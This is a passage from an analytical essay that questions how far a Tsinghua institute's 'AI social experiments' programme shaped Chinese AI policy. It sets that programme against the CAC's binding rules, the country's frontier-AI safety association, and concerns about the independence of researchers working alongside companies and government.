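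No public list identifies who drafted the guidelines. Chinese national standards usually name the organisations and people who wrote them, but these guidelines are a policy document and credit only the agencies that issued them. Ru Peng, of Tsinghua's public policy school, published a one-page article, Ru (2025), in *Standardization of intelligent social governance*, so others at the university were working on the subject. Range's commercial interests are more relevant here than they were to the bases, because its joint institute with Tsinghua already existed and its aims included such standards. However, there is no sign that the company took part.

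## The case that the institute's influence was narrow

Su Jun's group very probably supplied the experimental procedure in the 2025 guidelines, but most companies can ignore those guidelines. A sceptic could therefore accept all the evidence of borrowed text and still think the institute affected how officials study AI but not how they control it. Most of this case is inferred from the record. The published criticism that supports it is about experiments with technology in general, not the institute.

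### Who first spoke of an "intelligent society"

The claim to priority in *智能社会研究* is weak with respect to the name alone, since one of the book's own footnotes cites the State Council's use of "intelligent society" in 2017. Su and Huang Cui also mentioned the Japanese government's similar term in their December 2019 *Guangming Daily* article.

Su's team reply that by "intelligent society" they meant a new stage of human development in which people and machines, or "carbon-based" and "silicon-based" intelligence, develop together. They distinguish it from a "smart society", a term they trace to IBM's 2008 "Smart Planet" idea. In their view, "smart" suggests only quickness, while the Chinese word for "intelligent" also implies enabling people to do things.

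This reply is only partly convincing. The team distinguishes its concept from using AI to run society, but later counts that use as one of two kinds of intelligent-society governance. To explain what is new about this society, the team also relies heavily on generative AI, which few people used in 2019, so some of the definition is probably more recent than the call.

The method had predecessors too, although Su's supporters could make a better case for its novelty than for the name's. In an article in the *Smart Education Newsletter*, the education scholars Hao Xiangjun and Gu Xiaoqing trace it to the German scholar Wolfgang Krohn. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, Krohn argued that some risks of a technology appear only once society is using it, so introducing it is itself an experiment. Su, Huang and Wei Yuming cite this work in their 2020 paper.

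Chinese scholars had also taken up the idea. In 2017 Liu Yuqiang proposed social experiments as a way to govern technology, using the introduction of chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, as the example. A year later Liu Junqiang and two colleagues published an article on what China could learn from social experiments about its policy pilots.

Krohn's experiments have no fixed design, and people learn from them largely through accidents, whereas Su's group wanted planned measurements and comparison groups. However, American social scientists had been running experiments of that kind for decades, and Su's group also cites them. The group's own contribution is therefore the proposal to run such experiments on AI across China, which is a smaller claim than inventing the idea of an intelligent society but much easier to defend.

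### Where the binding rules came from

A more serious objection is that regulators seem to have written China's most important AI rules without the institute. Between 2021 and 2023 the CAC and other departments issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows the first two sets of rules back to the people and events behind them. Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, spoke to advisers who had helped with the drafting.

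The rules on recommendation algorithms began with the party's wish to control the news. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, said that his popular news app Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not teach its readers values. The *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, rebutted him that month and ran three articles against recommendation algorithms in September 2017. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

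The CAC then looked for technical advice. In 2019 it asked an industry alliance to form a committee on AI and online content, led by a think tank under the industry ministry. The committee drafted a pledge for companies, technical requirements for recommendation systems and ways to detect deepfakes. Zhejiang University, where Huang then taught, was a partner, but the only committee member Sheehan names is its leader, who came from the ministry's think tank.

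One part of these rules is especially hard to attribute to the institute. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* reported that delivery apps set such short deadlines that riders ran red lights, and some died. The article drew on sociologists who had spent years surveying riders. It caused a public outcry, and within a year the CAC had drafted a rule to protect the pay and rest of workers scheduled by algorithms. Advisers told Sheehan that the article had prompted the rule.

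AI social experiments were supposed to produce results like this one, in which researchers studied how AI was changing people's working lives and the government changed a rule. But Sheehan describes no connection between the sociologists and Su's programme, and journalists brought the sociologists' findings to the public.

The rules on synthetic media also had other origins. In February 2019 an internet user put one actress's face on another's body in a television clip. The clip spread so widely that two months later lawmakers proposed a ban on such misuse of people's likenesses. The technology company Tencent worried about heavy regulation, and in 2020 its research institute proposed "deep synthesis" as a more neutral term than "deepfake". The CAC adopted the term. It also created a public register of algorithms, which Liu Deliang, a legal scholar, had called for in 2016. During the drafting,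 another expert pointed to a similar list in New York City.

The best account of the generative AI rules is Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025). In April 2023 the CAC proposed requiring developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and their systems' output, a requirement that was practically impossible to meet. Chinese scholars held meetings and published suggested changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, in July, was considerably softer. Academic advice mattered here, but Singer and Sheehan single out Zhang Linghan rather than Su.

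Neither study mentions Su, the institute or the social experiments in its main text. This is good evidence that they were not prominent in making these rules, but it doesn't prove they had no part. Sheehan notes that the CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation and does not always publish their names. He was also writing about the CAC's rules for online services, so he had little reason to discuss pilot sites or standards.

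The CAC's structure may also explain why Su led an expert group for it but had no visible role in its main AI rules. According to Sheehan, each CAC bureau has its own network of experts. He thinks the bureau for internet law drafted the first two sets of rules, and a cybersecurity bureau appears to have drafted the third. Su's known contacts were in the information technology bureau, so Su may have been outside the networks of the bureaus that drafted the rules.

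The best evidence that the institute's influence reached further is that the State Council, which ranks above MOST, called for social experiments in its "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025. Xu (2026), in *Experimentalist Governance*, quotes the instruction to carry them out "in depth". The method has kept its place in national policy for six years, which is rare for an academic proposal. However, Xu describes the experiments in much the same words as MOST did and cites the ministry's guidelines rather than anything by Su.

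### Who advises on the most advanced AI

Su is also missing from the main account of how China joined international work on frontier AI (the most capable models), *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The study draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. It examines the China AI Safety and Development Association, which opened in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the government safety institutes in Britain and the United States.

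Singer and colleagues profile four people behind the association:

- Andrew Yao, the computer scientist, who has warned that AI could eliminate humanity;
- Xue Lan, who chaired the national committee on AI governance;
- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs;
- Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The first three work at Tsinghua, and the association uses a Tsinghua address and telephone number. The authors therefore didn't overlook Su's university, yet their main text names neither him nor the institute. Yao co-chairs the institute's academic advisory committee, but the authors link his influence to his scientific reputation, the other Tsinghua bodies he leads and his meetings with Western scientists.

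The institute was set up to study AI in ordinary use, so one wouldn't expect it to lead on catastrophic risks. But China's leaders may be growing more interested in those risks. In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, where Xi warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. Singer and colleagues think that Yao, Xue and their allies may have influenced this. If so, the scholars with the most influence on this question work at the same university as Su, but not with him.

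### Whether experiments changed any rules

The programme was meant to give officials evidence for better rules. When Su summed it up in June 2025, he counted scenarios and participants, which measure activity rather than results. The ministries' documents described so far also don't mention any rule or standard that officials changed because of an experiment's finding. Such a change may be recorded in a local notice or an internal report, so this objection rests on an absence of evidence and could be wrong.

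One example of a published experiment is Tong Lili's three-month test of 100 education apps at two schools, reported in the newsletter. Education researchers outside the institute carried it out. According to its title, the project would explore whether apps reduce pupils' workload and make learning more effective, but it measured only how well the apps worked. All the testing was "black-box", meaning that testers judged what the software did without looking at its code.

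Tong's first conclusion was that AI was spreading in education apps and that the apps had no obvious features that conflicted with how children learn. Many could choose revision exercises based on a pupil's mistakes and mark the answers automatically. She recommended matching the apps more closely to how pupils think at different ages.

The test could not answer the question in its title because it did not measure homework hours or learning and had no comparison group. Two schools are also too few to represent the country, and three months is short for a programme that Su had described as "long-period".

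Tong hoped that experiments in schools would lead to standards for choosing digital materials. The government was already regulating education apps by other means. In August 2019 eight departments had told providers to register their apps by the end of the year, and in February 2022 the Ministry of Education planned a system for reviewing technology before schools could use it. In the passages the newsletter reprints, the officials don't mention any experiment as a reason for these measures.

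It may be too early to expect results, since the ministries named the bases only in 2021 and some effects take years to appear. Other kinds of trials have had an effect sooner. Xu gives the example of self-driving cars, for which China has 17 national test zones and more than 35,000 kilometres of test roads. Cities have passed rules on who is liable for accidents, and Xu credits local trials with helping to put a national law on the legislature's agenda. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two car models that can drive themselves under certain conditions, on set roads in Beijing and Chongqing.

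These trials support Su's general view that governments can learn from technology in use. But the industry ministry and local governments ran the trials mainly to find out whether the cars were safe, so they don't show that Su's own experiments worked. Loneliness, inequality and changes in how children learn are much harder to measure than crashes.

### Whether the researchers were independent

The bases have to promote AI and study its harms at the same time, with technology suppliers as partners. The claim that this biased the findings is an inference, but published work gives good reasons to worry. Xu warns that companies may hide the risks of a trial to get a product into use sooner, alter data, or select the results they like. Trials with leading companies can also miss the needs of small firms and vulnerable people. Xu adds that organisers often shorten the explanation of risks and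 the time people have to consent.

Xu was writing about AI trials in general and did not discuss the bases. Tong's plan for experiments in schools shows how the problem could arise there. She wanted an independent third party to organise the experiments and the people under study to know about them. But she also expected technology suppliers to provide the underlying data and the algorithms for measuring results, which could let a supplier largely assess its own work.

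Hao and Gu are harsher about companies, writing that investors have pushed immature products into classrooms for profit, harming teachers and pupils. They still favour experiments in real schools. Like Su and Huang, they want to learn a technology's effects before it becomes hard to change. The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty of doing this.

I think they are right. Researchers can't learn in a laboratory how an AI tutor will change a teacher's job, so they need access to schools and companies. The remedy is to limit what those partners control. Xu suggests outside evaluators, separate consent for high-risk trials and a right to leave at any time. But Xu also wants companies to lead the trials, and to be exempt from liability for some unintended harm if they report the risks, follow the agreed plan and are open about their progress. That would give a great deal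 of power to the companies, which have the most to gain from a good result.

Range's partnership with Tsinghua raises a similar doubt, because the company would gain nothing from a finding that schools or hospitals should use less AI. There is no evidence that Range has interfered with the institute's research.

The institute's closeness to the government is probably the bigger problem. Sheehan observes that China's AI rules give citizens meaningful protection from companies but not from the party-state. Many of the bases study AI in public services and city management, where the government is the user. A scholar who found that one of these systems was harming residents would have to report the harm to the officials who had chosen the system.
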